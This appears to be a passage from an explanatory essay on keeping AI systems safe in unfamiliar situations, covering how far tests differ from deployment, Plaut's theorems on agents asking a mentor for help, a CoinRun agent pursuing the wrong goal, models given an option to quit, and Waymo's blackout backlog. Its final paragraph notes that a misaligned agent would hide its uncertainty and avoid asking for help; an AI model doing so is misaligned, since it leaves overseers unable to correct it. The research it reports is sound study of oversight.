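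Building tests from real traffic reduces the difference between testing and deployment. K was at least 86 for OpenAI's traditional tests, but the same calculation gives a minimum of only 1.1 for its tests that continued real conversations. The true K could be much larger, because GPT-5.2 judged the transcripts and may have missed differences that matter. Old traffic also contains no examples of a tool that users do not yet have. Staged release can supply them, because developers can use conversations from each stage to build the next tests.

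### Asking for help

A system can also hand unfamiliar cases to a person. Plaut argues that learning by trial and error is not enough when mistakes are permanent. In his "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, so an agent that can learn only by trying them can't tell which is which until its choice is permanent.

Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent with a mentor can avoid this problem. The agent asks for help when its situation is too far from anything it has seen, and the mentor demonstrates what to do. Over T steps, both the number of requests and the total reward lost relative to the mentor grow more slowly than T. If the requests grew like √T, for example, the agent would ask about 1,000 times in a million steps. A permanent mistake reduces the reward at every later step, so the chance of making one early must also shrink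 as T grows.

The theorem assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, and that a mentor is always available. It also assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two states are, which Plaut calls unrealistic. As with a Wasserstein ball, somebody has to choose a distance that reflects which situations are alike.

Liaw and Plaut prove a related theorem that does not require a mentor. The agent can choose a safe fallback, such as doing nothing, and explores cautiously outward from familiar states. The theorem requires situations to be drawn independently from one distribution and rewards to change gradually, so that states close to a safe one are not disastrous.

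Recognizing unfamiliar situations proved difficult in CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run to the wall instead of collecting the coin. Two simple rules worked best. Under the first, the agent asked for help when it gave no action a high probability. Under the second, it asked at random with a fixed chance at every step, so it was more likely to have asked the longer a level lasted. Plaut points out that the second rule works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, and that help might arrive too late if the wrong goal were dangerous.

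Language models can also quit a task. Plaut and colleagues gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with tools and told them to stop if they could not rule out negative consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. The experiment did not test models that were only told to be careful, so the option to quit may not explain the improvement.

Requests for help can also arrive at once. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The spike in requests still created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management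 failure" rather than a software fault.

Requests for help can quickly exceed what one person can answer. A person who answers two requests a minute can look after 100 cars if each asks once every 100 minutes. If every car needs help after ten minutes of driving, each gets an answer only once every 50 minutes and spends 40 of them waiting. Plaut's theorem limits the total number of requests from one agent, but not how many agents ask at the same time.

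Stopping is not always a safe fallback either. Some of the stalled cars blocked others, and a Stanford CIS commentary notes that this is hard to resolve if remote assistance handles each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of stopped cars blocking roads after an earthquake or during a fire.

All of this assumes the system wants help when it needs it. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends the approach as part of training, when an agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to ask, not as a way to detect a system that already has the wrong goal.
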